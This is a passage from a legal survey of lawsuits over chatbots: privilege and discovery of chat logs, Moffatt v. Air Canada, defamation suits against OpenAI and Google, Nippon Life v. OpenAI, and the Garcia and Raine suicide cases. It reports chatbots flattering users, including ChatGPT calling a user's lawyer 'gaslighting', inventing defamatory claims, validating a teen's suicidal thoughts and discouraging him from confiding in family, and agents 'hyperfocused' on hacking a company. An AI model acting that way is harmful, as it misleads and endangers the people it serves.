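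Legislators could create a privilege for conversations with AI, but the judges in these cases had no such statute to apply. A state statute would not have protected Heppner, because federal courts apply federal privilege law in federal prosecutions. Congress would have to create the privilege, or federal judges would have to recognise it, as the US Supreme Court recognised one for conversations with psychotherapists in 1996. Either would need to decide which products qualify, whether the privilege covers all conversations or only those about law and health, and how to exclude people who use a chatbot to plan a crime.

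### Whether a chatbot should be a confidential adviser

Bridget Mary McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, and Shlomo Klapper, who runs a company that makes AI for courts, argue that Rakoff wrongly treated a tool as a person. As Langan and colleagues summarise their argument, telling a secret to another person is risky because that person may repeat it or have to testify about it, but software cannot choose to repeat a secret or give testimony. McCormack and Klapper add that lawyers already store confidential files with cloud companies that have technical access to them.

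Langan and colleagues accept that the cloud companies' terms are similar but warn, as the ABA did, that a tool may learn from what users type and later reveal it. Researchers have extracted long passages of training text from several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This risk distinguishes chatbots from word processors, but it is a weak reason to deny all confidentiality. Much of the research concerns books and text that appeared many times in the training data, and Langan and colleagues concede that the risk may be small enough to count as reasonable.

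Rakoff's approach could also affect people who use AI only to communicate with a lawyer. *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner* (Curl and Kshirsagar, 2026) gives the example of a defendant who uses an AI translator. Privilege normally survives the presence of a human interpreter, and it would be odd if using a cheaper substitute destroyed it. Curl and Kshirsagar also think the ruling threatens the access to legal services that AI can provide. Dominguez Braswell had a similar concern about people without lawyers, whom courts hold to the same standards as everyone else.

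These are good arguments for protecting notes, drafts and translations that someone makes for a lawyer or for their own lawsuit, but not for giving a chatbot the status of a lawyer, because its provider does not take on a lawyer's duties by answering a legal question. A general privilege would also hide evidence available nowhere else, such as a fraudster's questions about how to mislead an auditor. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued in 2025 that conversations with AI should have protection like that for conversations with a doctor or lawyer. Such a privilege would benefit his company by sparing it some demands for its users' conversations.

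### The order for 20 million conversations

Courts can also require a provider to keep or hand over the conversations of people who are not involved in a lawsuit. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI in Manhattan for copyright infringement, and they wanted to see how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had chosen to erase. The order stopped applying to new conversations that September.

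In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers' lawyers a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI had offered to search the sample and hand over only the relevant conversations, arguing that nearly all the others were unrelated to the case. But measuring how often ChatGPT copies articles also requires the conversations in which it does not. Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's order on 5 January 2026.

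In *Heppner*, Rakoff cited Stein's decision for the view that users have no substantial privacy interest in conversations they voluntarily share with a platform that normally keeps them. The two cases are only loosely comparable, because the publishers in Stein's case were to receive conversations without names, under an order restricting their use, whereas the prosecutors in *Heppner* wanted to read the conversations of a man they were about to put on trial.

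Removing names also protects people only imperfectly. A woman who describes her divorce, her employer and her small town may be recognisable even without her name. She is not a party to the copyright case and will probably never know that her conversation is in the sample, so she has little chance to object. Recchio, by contrast, knew about the subpoena for his conversations and persuaded Fischer to quash it.

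### Chat logs in a prosecution

Conversations unrelated to preparing a defence have even less protection. Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (2026) quotes a Washington Post report on "a growing number of Americans" whose private chats have become public this way. Families also use chat logs as evidence in lawsuits over users' deaths.

Federal prosecutors in Los Angeles used ChatGPT records in their October 2025 complaint against Jonathan Rinderknecht. They alleged that he started a fire on New Year's Day 2025 that smouldered underground and flared up a week later as the Palisades Fire, which killed 12 people. According to the complaint, he had asked ChatGPT months before the fire for a picture that included a burning forest and people fleeing. On the night of the first fire, he asked whether someone is at fault if a cigarette starts one. Prosecutors alleged that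 he wanted to leave a record of an innocent explanation. He pleaded not guilty.

Hearsay rules do not bar such evidence, because prosecutors may use a defendant's own statements against him. The messages' value as proof is less certain. Many people ask for pictures of disasters, so the first request is weak evidence of a plan. The question about the cigarette is stronger evidence because of its timing, but a person who had started a fire by accident might also have asked it.

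## False statements by chatbots: Moffatt v. Air Canada and Walters v. OpenAI

A false answer from a chatbot can cost the person who reads it money, or damage the reputation of the person it describes. Two early decisions had opposite outcomes. In February 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misled about a refund. In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused a radio host of embezzlement.

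### The refund advice in Moffatt

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, the airline's discount for people travelling because of a death in the family. According to the chatbot, a customer who had "already travelled" could claim the discount within 90 days of the date the ticket was issued. The answer linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the airline gave no discount after the trip.

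Moffatt bought the outbound ticket that day and the return ticket five days later, then applied for the discount on 17 November. In February 2023 an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides could not agree on a refund. Moffatt, who had no lawyer, took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

Tribunal member Christopher Rivers (2024) decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* as a claim for negligent misrepresentation, a careless false statement that harms someone who relies on it. Moffatt had to prove five things on the balance of probabilities.

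Moffatt's claim required Air Canada to owe a duty of care, which it did because it was selling a service to a consumer. The chatbot's statement also had to be untrue or misleading, and the airline's own web page showed that it was.

The third element was carelessness, and Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The airline pointed out that the correct rule was on the linked page, but it could not explain why customers should trust that page more than the chatbot, or why they should have to check one part of a website against another. The finding rests on little evidence because Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. Rivers inferred carelessness from the mistake and the airline's weak answers.

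For the same reasons, he found that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot, which satisfied the fourth element. He also believed that Moffatt would not have flown at short notice for the full fare, since Moffatt had asked about the discount before booking and applied for it within a week.

The last element was loss. Air Canada argued that its tariff, the contract terms for its flights, protected it anyway. Rivers rejected the argument because the airline never gave him a copy of the relevant terms.

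### How Rivers calculated the award

An Air Canada employee had told Moffatt by telephone that the bereavement fare was about C$380 each way. Rivers accepted this figure because the airline, which knew the true fare, did not provide a different one. Moffatt had claimed C$880 by assuming that the C$380 included taxes and airport charges. Rivers thought these would be added to the fare, which reduced the claim.

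| | Vancouver to Toronto | Toronto to Vancouver | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fare paid | 695.00 | 681.00 | |
| Fixed charges | 62.12 | 67.12 | |
| Tax | 37.86 | 97.26 | |
| **Total paid** | **794.98** | **845.38** | **1,640.36** |
| Bereavement fare | 380.00 | 380.00 | |
| Fixed charges | 62.12 | 67.12 | |
| Tax | 22.11 | 58.13 | |
| **Total with discount** | **464.23** | **505.25** | **969.48** |

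The difference between the total paid and the discounted total is C$670.88, but Rivers awarded C$650.88. He understated the total paid by C$10, at C$1,630.36, and overstated the discounted total by C$10, at C$979.48. With C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees, Air Canada had to pay C$812.02.

Damages for negligent misrepresentation are usually meant to put people where they would have been if nobody had misled them. Rivers in effect gave Moffatt the discount the chatbot had described, which is closer to enforcing a promise. The two approaches lead to the same sum if correct advice would have led Moffatt to claim the discount before flying, but Rivers did not discuss that.

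### Whether a chatbot can answer for itself

Air Canada also argued, without giving a reason, that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He considered a chatbot to be just part of a company's website, and the company to be responsible for everything on the site.

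Air Canada's argument fails even on its own terms. Comparing the chatbot to a "servant" makes the airline's position worse, because employers generally have to pay for their employees' carelessness at work. A chatbot also has no money, so a customer who could sue only the chatbot would have no remedy.

California has ruled out a similar argument by statute. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still raise other defences, including that the system did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly to blame. An airline sued in California over the same advice could therefore argue that the customer should have followed the link, and the customer would still have to prove every element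 of the claim.

*Moffatt* has received far more attention than its legal weight justifies. A small-claims tribunal's ruling binds only the parties, and no higher court appears to have tested Air Canada's argument as of early December 2026. The legal scholar Steve Hedley (2024), introducing *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* to a mailing list, called it a "low-level decision" with rather superficial analysis. An employee represented the airline, so the tribunal did not hear the best case for its side. The Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman (2024), in a piece titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, described the decision as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools.

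The step may be even smaller than that, because the chatbot may have been an older kind that retrieves answers written by employees. Moffatt's conversation took place a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. If the chatbot was of that older kind, someone at Air Canada had probably written down the wrong rule, and it is easy to call that careless. A company that uses a language model might test it on thousands of questions and still miss a wrong answer. A judge would then have to decide how much testing is reasonable, and Rivers's decision gives no guidance on that question.

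### What Walters had to prove

Moffatt was the person whom the chatbot misled. Someone whom a chatbot describes falsely to other people usually has to sue for defamation instead.

On 3 May 2023 a journalist, Fred Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise the complaint in a lawsuit he was writing about. In ChatGPT's summary, the complaint accused Mark Walters, who presents a radio programme on gun rights, of defrauding the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, and embezzling its money. The lawsuit had nothing to do with Walters, and Riehl did not publish the summary. Walters sued OpenAI in what was apparently the first lawsuit over defamation by a chatbot, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025).

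American states define defamation in slightly different ways, but a plaintiff generally has to show that the defendant made a false and damaging statement of fact about him and communicated it to at least one other person, which lawyers call "publication". The plaintiff must also prove fault and, in many cases, harm. The law may presume harm for some serious accusations, such as that the plaintiff committed a crime.

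The required degree of fault depends on who the plaintiff is. A private person usually has to prove negligence. A public figure has to prove "actual malice", which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Despite the name, the plaintiff does not have to prove spite. The proof of actual malice must be clear and convincing, a heavier burden than a preponderance of the evidence.

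### Three grounds for OpenAI

Judge Tracie Cason refused to dismiss the case in January 2024 in a one-page order with little explanation, as Law360's *OpenAI Must Face Defamation Suit From Ga. Radio Host* reported. On 19 May 2025, after considering the evidence, she granted OpenAI summary judgment. Wilson Sonsini (2025), the law firm that represented OpenAI, emphasises that she ruled on several independent grounds, so Walters would have needed to overcome all of them for his case to continue.

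Cason first held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as fact, according to Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025). ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" him that it sometimes gives inaccurate information, according to the order as quoted in MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025). It had also generated a message that it could not open the link he gave it. Riehl admitted that he had not believed the summary, as Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) notes.

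To show fault, Walters argued that OpenAI had promoted ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing that it could invent facts. Cason did not think this was enough for actual malice, because knowing that a system sometimes makes mistakes is different from knowing that a particular answer is probably false. Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known this about the answer Riehl received. He could not prove negligence either, because he offered no evidence of what a reasonable developer would have done differently.

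Finally, Walters could not recover any damages. He conceded that the answer had caused him no loss. He had also never asked OpenAI for a correction, which Georgia law requires before a plaintiff can claim punitive damages (extra money intended to punish the defendant).

### Whether a warning should always protect the developer

Cason's conclusion about the reader fits the facts. Riehl was a journalist asking about a document he could check, and ChatGPT had just produced a message that it could not open the document. That message was a specific reason to distrust the summary that followed, and a much stronger one than a standard warning about possible mistakes at the bottom of every screen.

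A standard warning that a chatbot may make mistakes does not identify which answers are wrong. If a chatbot is right in 95 of every 100 answers about people, a reader who knows this still has good reason to believe any one of them. If the next version is right in 99 of every 100, the reader has even better reason, although the warning has not changed. A newspaper could not avoid liability by printing on each page that some of its stories may be false.

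A developer cannot check millions of answers before users see them, and if every mistake led to liability, developers might block questions about named people, including useful ones. This is the best argument for giving warnings more weight. But the fault requirement already deals with much of this problem, since a developer that has taken reasonable care is not negligent merely because one answer was wrong. The person described in the answer also never saw the warning or agreed to take the risk.

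A warning is also a poor defence once the developer knows about a particular falsehood. If a man tells a developer that its chatbot calls him a murderer, and the chatbot keeps doing so for months, the developer cannot rely on a general warning to show that it did not know. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, reads Cason as implying that steps to reduce hallucinations always rule out actual malice. That would go too far, because a developer's efforts to reduce errors in general do not show what it did about the one it had been told of.

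Judges could instead treat a warning as evidence of how a reasonable reader would understand a chatbot's answer, and give it more weight if it was prominent and specific. OpenAI would still have defeated Walters's claim under this approach.

### Wolf River Electric and other suits against Google

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, says it lost customers because of a false statement by Google's AI. Late in 2024, its sales staff noticed customers cancelling contracts. Former customers said they had read in Google search results that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state attorney general over deceptive sales practices, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*. The attorney general had never sued Wolf River. He had sued other solar companies, according to TechHelp's *A court just ruled Google liable for false AI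 claims*, and Google's system may have confused Wolf River with them.

The statements appeared in an AI Overview, the summary that Google places above its search results. *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (The Star, 2025) reported that Wolf River's executives tried to correct the overview with Google's tools and failed. Wolf River sued Google in a Minnesota state court in March 2025.

If Wolf River can prove these allegations, it will have much of the evidence that Walters lacked. It will be able to show that customers believed the statement and acted on it, and to calculate its losses from the cancelled contracts. The failed corrections may show that Google knew about the error, or should have. As a private business, Wolf River may also need to prove only negligence. No ruling on Google's liability appears to have been reported by early December 2026.

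James Keene, a former FBI operative whose story became the television series *Black Bird*, is suing Google in federal court in Chicago. He alleges that in May 2025 an AI Overview described him as serving a life sentence and cited Wikipedia, which contained no such claim. In September 2026 Judge Thomas Durkin let part of the case continue. Keene's amended complaint, filed on 14 October, alleges that false statements kept appearing until late September (Bot Mutiny, *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google*, 2026). In Canada, the musician Ashley MacIsaac alleges that a concert was cancelled because an AI Overview linked him to criminal offences, Search Engine Journal reported. Google no longer displays that summary.

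### Robby Starbuck's suits against Meta and Google

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker, sued Meta in Delaware in April 2025 after its AI falsely linked him to the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. He said he had been in Tennessee that day. He asked for more than $5 million, according to Fortune. The parties settled in August 2025 without a ruling on whether Meta was liable, and Starbuck became an adviser to Meta on AI bias.

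He sued Google in the same state that October over 22 statements that its AI had allegedly generated between 14 August and 17 October. The statements included claims that he had committed sexual assault, stalked someone and shot a man in the leg. Google does not argue that any of this is true. On 24 July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss the case (*Starbuck v. Google LLC*, 2026).

The 22 statements date from 2025, after Google had merged Bard, its first chatbot, into Gemini, although Claims Journal (2026) described the suit as being about Bard. Starbuck uses Bard's earlier output to argue that Google already knew about the problem. In December 2023 he complained publicly that Bard had linked him to a white supremacist. A Google employee tried to help him, then wrote in February 2024 that she had failed and had resigned.

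Google first argued that Starbuck had not identified anyone who read the statements. He replied that two people he did not name had asked him about similar claims. He also cited a statement generated by Google's AI that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he could not rely on that statement while claiming that the AI habitually produced falsehoods.

Google has a strong objection to the chatbot's figure as evidence, because a chatbot does not ordinarily have access to a count of other people's conversations and a language model can easily invent an exact number. Adams still accepted the allegation for now, because Delaware law requires only that a plaintiff could possibly succeed. Federal courts require a plausible claim, so a federal judge might have been less generous. Starbuck can now seek Google's own records, which would be far better evidence.

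The second dispute was about actual malice, since both sides accepted for this motion that Starbuck is a public figure. Starbuck had again quoted the AI, which had generated an admission of a "deliberate, engineered bias" against him, but this is no more reliable than the count of users. His letters to Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025 matter more, because he sent both before the first of the 22 statements. Google had a chance to stop the statements if the letters described the same accusations, but it could hardly have known about different ones that its system had not yet produced. Nobody had given Adams the letters, so she assumed in Starbuck's favour that they might help him. At trial he will have to prove what the people responsible for the AI's output knew, not just that someone at Google received a letter.

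Google relied heavily on *Walters*, but Adams pointed out that Cason had decided that case after seeing the evidence. Delaware law also does not require proof that a reader believed the statement. Adams had no evidence of which warnings Google had displayed to which users, so she left the question of warnings for later. She also did not decide whether an AI's output can be defamatory, because Google had assumed for the purposes of its motion that it can.

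### A German ruling against Google

A court in Munich has gone further than these American judges and held Google responsible for its AI's false statements. So (2026) reported in June, in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*, that AI Overviews had linked two local publishers to scams. Earlier in the year, the publishers had formally demanded that Google stop, but the false information stayed up, according to ASIS International (2026).

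Search engines usually have some protection from such claims because they direct readers to pages that other people wrote. In the United States, this protection comes mainly from a federal statute, Section 230. It fits poorly when an overview invents a connection found on none of the linked pages, because nobody else wrote the false statement. The Munich result is also easier to defend because the publishers' demand gave Google a chance to correct specific errors. Google called the errors narrow and said it would appeal, so the ruling may not be final even in Germany.

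### ChatGPT as an unlicensed lawyer

An American insurer is suing OpenAI over legal work that ChatGPT did for the insurer's opponent. Nippon Life (2026) filed its complaint in federal court in Chicago on 4 March, asking for $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages.

The complaint concerns Graciela Dela Torre, who settled a disability benefits claim against Nippon in January 2024. A year later she wanted to reopen it, but her lawyer told her she could not. According to Nippon, she uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was "gaslighting" her, and ChatGPT answered that he was. She dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to draft a motion to reopen the case. A judge denied the motion in February 2025, writing that "second thoughts" were not a valid reason.

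She then added Nippon to a second lawsuit. Nippon says that case has had 44 motions and similar filings, and 14 requests for the judge to accept facts without proof. One document cited *Carr v. Gateway*, but no such decision appears at the volume and page given.

Nippon claims that OpenAI induced Dela Torre to break the settlement, helped her abuse the court process, and practised law without a licence. The first claim requires proof that OpenAI knew of the settlement and intended her to break it. Nippon argues that OpenAI knew because Dela Torre had described the settlement to ChatGPT, but people at OpenAI don't necessarily know what a user has told ChatGPT. The complaint also shows that Dela Torre wrote to her lawyer about reopening the settlement on 3 January 2025, four days before she allegedly began using ChatGPT for legal help. The idea of reopening it therefore seems to have been hers,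 though ChatGPT may have made the filings possible, as Nippon also alleges.

In May, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case. It argued that ChatGPT has no legal knowledge or skill to apply because it is not a person, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*. It also argued that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and to use ChatGPT as a tool, and that the judge in her own case could deal with any improper arguments.

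Daniel Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, thinks OpenAI is inconsistent in denying that ChatGPT practises law while praising it for widening access to justice. The two positions may be compatible, since a book of legal forms can help people without practising law. But unlike a book, ChatGPT can take a lawyer's letter and produce an answer about it, which is closer to what a lawyer does for a client.

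Calling ChatGPT a tool does not by itself protect OpenAI. Rivers held Air Canada responsible because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. But that case concerned negligent misrepresentation, which requires only carelessness, while Nippon accuses OpenAI of inducing someone to break a contract, which requires knowledge and intent. Nippon replies that OpenAI showed intent through the way it trained the model, and knew about the conversations because it monitors them. Nippon has also cited an OpenAI report that described some of OpenAI's AI agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal when they hacked another company. Neither the training nor that description shows that anyone at OpenAI wanted Dela Torre to break her settlement.

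California's new statute would probably allow OpenAI's argument about knowledge, because the argument denies an element of Nippon's claim without blaming an autonomous AI. In any case, Nippon is suing under Illinois law.

The licensing claim does not depend on the same kind of intent, but it has other difficulties. Nippon relies on an Illinois statute from the 1800s that bars unlicensed people from practising law. Kalish points out that a 1917 statute barring corporations from providing legal services, which Nippon did not use, looks like a better fit. The older law's purpose also fits Nippon's claim poorly. In an 1841 case that Kalish cites, the Illinois Supreme Court said the licensing requirement protected the person represented from the "ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders". In this dispute that person is Dela Torre, and the company suing is her opponent.

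The case was still pending on 9 October 2026, and apparently no ruling on OpenAI's request had been reported by early December. If the judge dismisses the licensing claim because the older statute covers only people, another plaintiff could still bring a claim under the 1917 statute.

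## Injuries and deaths of chatbot users: Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide at 14 in February 2024, after ten months of talking to characters on the app Character.AI. Garcia blamed a chatbot for his death. In October 2024 she sued Character Technologies, which developed the app, along with its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google in a federal court in Florida. In May 2025 the judge allowed nearly all of her claims to continue. The parties then settled, so no jury decided whether the app had caused the death.

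### What Garcia alleged

Character.AI users chat with "characters", whose lines a language model generates. Some characters imitate celebrities or fictional people, and users can create their own. Garcia's *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* (2024) begins by accusing AI developers of deliberately giving their systems human qualities to blur the line between fiction and reality. She later amended the complaint, and Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida summarised the new version in an *Order* (2025).

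According to Garcia, Sewell began using the app in April 2023, when it was rated for ages 12 and over, and was addicted to it within a couple of months. He talked mostly to characters based on *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were romantic or sexual. Another character was labeled a licensed therapist. The characters' messages included stammers and filler sounds, and many characters claimed to be real people when users asked.

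Sewell withdrew from his family and left his school basketball team. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and blamed social media. His parents took away his phone on 23 February 2024. Five days later he found it and sent his last messages to one of the characters, saying that he would come home to her. The program generated a reply asking him to do so. Neither message mentioned suicide, so a filter that looked only for dangerous words would probably have missed them.

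### What the judge decided

Conway was ruling on motions to dismiss, so she assumed the allegations were true. The defendants first argued that Character.AI was a service, which would defeat the product liability claims. Courts generally refuse to treat ideas, words or images as products. In one case that Conway cited, a mother blamed a video game for inspiring a player to stab her son, and the court held that the game's ideas were not a product. But a Florida trial court had treated the Lyft app as a product when a person hit by a Lyft driver alleged that the app's design had distracted the driver.

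Conway likewise held that Character.AI was a product where Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app, but not where they arose from "ideas or expressions within the app".

The defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred every claim. Conway agreed that Character Technologies could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but at such an early stage of the case she was "not prepared to hold" that the characters' output was speech. The defendants had compared the app to video games and social media, which the Supreme Court has protected, but had not explained how the app was similar. Conway also cited a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who asked whether a human makes an expressive choice when a platform lets a language model decide which posts are hateful. Conway did not rule that the output was unprotected, and the defendants could have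 raised the argument again with more evidence.

#### Google's part

Shazeer and De Freitas had developed an earlier language model, LaMDA, at Google. According to Garcia, Google refused to release it in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies, and the two men left to found Character Technologies. In 2023 Google began supplying the company with computing services.

Conway allowed Garcia to pursue two theories of liability against Google. The first was that Google was liable as the maker of a component, because it had allegedly contributed the underlying technology and helped to build it into the app. The second was that Google had knowingly given substantial help to a company selling a defective product. Routine business services do not count as substantial help, but Garcia alleged that Google had tailored its services to Character Technologies and that the app could not have existed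 without them.

The evidence that Google knew the app was defective was weaker. Conway relied on internal Google research into the dangers of its own models, including LaMDA. A company can know that its unreleased model might mislead users without knowing that another company's app is defective. Google's $2.7 billion licensing deal with Character Technologies came five months after Sewell's death, so the deal could not have contributed to it. Google told Law360, in *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, that it had not designed or managed the app or any component of it. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, describes the "complex history" between the companies, which a jury would have had to sort out.

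Conway dismissed only the claim that the defendants had intentionally caused Garcia emotional distress, because their conduct was not outrageous enough under Florida law and they had not directed it at her. Conway gave Garcia time to gather evidence on whether a Florida court had power over the two founders.

### The settlement and the bankruptcy

*Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026) dates the settlement to 2025, but the parties told the court about it in January 2026. Families with similar cases in Texas, Colorado and New York settled at about the same time. The companies did not disclose the terms. Courts dismiss settled cases at the parties' request, so the dismissals do not mean that the families' claims were weak.

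Conway's order therefore remains one trial judge's early ruling. Nobody has established whether the app was defective, whether it caused Sewell's death or what Google knew. No appeals court reviewed her treatment of the First Amendment.

On 12 October 2026 Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells itself under court supervision. In court papers quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company blamed high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reported that Disney had agreed to pay $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to the company's intellectual property.

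Character.AI's Chapter 11 filing would normally pause lawsuits against the company, and people with unpaid claims must seek a share of its assets. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company owes more than $50 million and describes Disney's offer as the starting bid in a planned auction. If the sale raised only $20 million, it would cover less than 40% of the debt, before bankruptcy costs. People injured by the app who have not settled now have a stronger reason to sue Google, which can pay.

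### Faults in design and objections to words

Many courts would judge Garcia's design claims by whether a reasonable alternative design existed. Some of the faults she alleged fit this test easily because they do not depend on what a character wrote, but others are harder to separate from the conversations.

| Alleged fault | Possible alternative | Does the claim depend on the words? |
|---|---|---|
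| No check of users' ages | Verify age before allowing access | No |
| No way to report a conversation | Add a reporting button | No |
| Human mannerisms and claims to be human | Remind users that they are talking to a program | Partly |
| Sexual messages and remarks about suicide | Block or end such conversations | Mostly |

Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". This goes too far if it means that any objection to a chatbot's words can become a design claim, since every conversation on the app depends on the app's design. It would be better to ask what the alternative design would change. For example, an age check might have kept Sewell off the app whatever its characters wrote, although he could have lied about his age.

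Language models blur the distinction between design and content because their words result from design choices. Nobody at Character Technologies wrote the replies that Sewell received, but the company chose the training data, the behaviour that training rewarded and the instructions given to the model. A plaintiff can therefore object to a general tendency, such as agreeing with whatever a user says, without objecting to any particular sentence.

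An expert could measure such a tendency by running, say, 10,000 simulated conversations in which a user hints at self-harm. Suppose the released model encouraged self-harm in 300 of them, while a version trained differently did so in 30 and was just as useful for other purposes. That would be good evidence of a reasonable alternative. The developer could still answer that deciding which views its system expresses is an editorial choice, which would raise the free speech argument again.

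The premise of a failure-to-warn claim is that the seller may sell the product as it is but should have warned buyers about a danger. For a chatbot, the danger might be that a lonely child becomes dependent on it. A parent would not learn this from a notice that answers may be inaccurate, like the one that helped OpenAI in *Walters*.

The plaintiff must also show that a warning would have made a difference. The defendants argued that Garcia had not alleged that she monitored Sewell's technology or read warnings. Conway found it enough at that stage that Garcia alleged she would have stopped him from using the app if she had known the risks. Her claim has some support, since his parents found him a therapist and took away his phone without knowing which app mattered. At trial, though, a jury would have had to decide whether his parents would have noticed a warning on a child's phone.

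### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco on 26 August. According to their law firm, Edelson (2026), this was the first wrongful death lawsuit against OpenAI. The complaint alleges that the model GPT-4o made Adam psychologically dependent, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. According to MLex's *California litigation over chatbot safety*, the claims include defective design and failure to warn, under both strict liability and negligence.

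The Raines allege that OpenAI already had technology that blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). If this is true, it particularly helps their design claim, because they can point to an alternative that OpenAI had already built. OpenAI might reply that a request for song lyrics is easier to recognise than a suicidal user, and that ending the conversation could leave that user with no one to talk to. On the day the Raines sued, the company published a blog post about safeguards it hoped to improve.

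In its formal answer, filed in November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It said that he had been having suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help. It also argued that he had broken its terms of use, and it relied on Section 230.

On 30 January 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy ordered the Raines' case coordinated with other lawsuits against OpenAI. California uses this procedure to bring similar lawsuits from different counties before one judge, and the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) lists cases from both Los Angeles and San Francisco. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13 lawsuits, while MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counted 12 and reported that all would pause until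 a trial judge took over.

By 1 December there were 33 cases, now before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI argues, as Character Technologies did, that it provides a service, not a product. No trial date appears to have been reported for the Raines' case.

### The First Amendment defence

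Developers argue that a chatbot's output is speech and that a damages award would restrict it just as a law would. Courts have rejected many lawsuits that blamed films, games or books for violence, partly for this reason.

Garcia replied that speech furthering harmful conduct is not protected, and that requiring age checks or a filter for obscene material would not restrict any permissible speech, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*. She added that even if the output was speech, the judge should apply intermediate scrutiny. Under that standard, a rule may burden speech if it serves an important public interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. The US Supreme Court used this standard in June 2025 to uphold a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography sites.

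The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, criticised Conway's analysis as "cursory" in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025). FIRE asked Conway to allow an appeal before the case ended, arguing that uncertainty about the First Amendment would discourage people from expressing themselves.

FIRE is probably right that Conway gave too little weight to readers. She had accepted that users have a right to receive speech, and a user can learn an idea from a paragraph whether or not a human wrote it. But treating the output as speech would not defeat every claim, because requiring an age check or a reporting button would leave an adult free to read the same conversation. The free-speech defence is much stronger against a claim that a chatbot should not have discussed a subject at all.

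### Section 230

Section 230 stops courts from treating an online service, such as a search engine, as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Plaintiffs argue that it doesn't cover ChatGPT's answers because nobody else wrote them. The statute defines a provider of information as anyone responsible for creating it "in whole or in part", which seems to include a company whose model generates the text. OpenAI can argue that the user's prompts and the training data came from other people, but a model that produces new sentences does much more than pass those on.

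Stan reported in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (June 2026) that courts had rejected Section 230 defences for chatbots. Conway's order in *Garcia* never mentions the statute, so the case is not an example. No appeals court appears to have decided whether Section 230 applies to chatbots.

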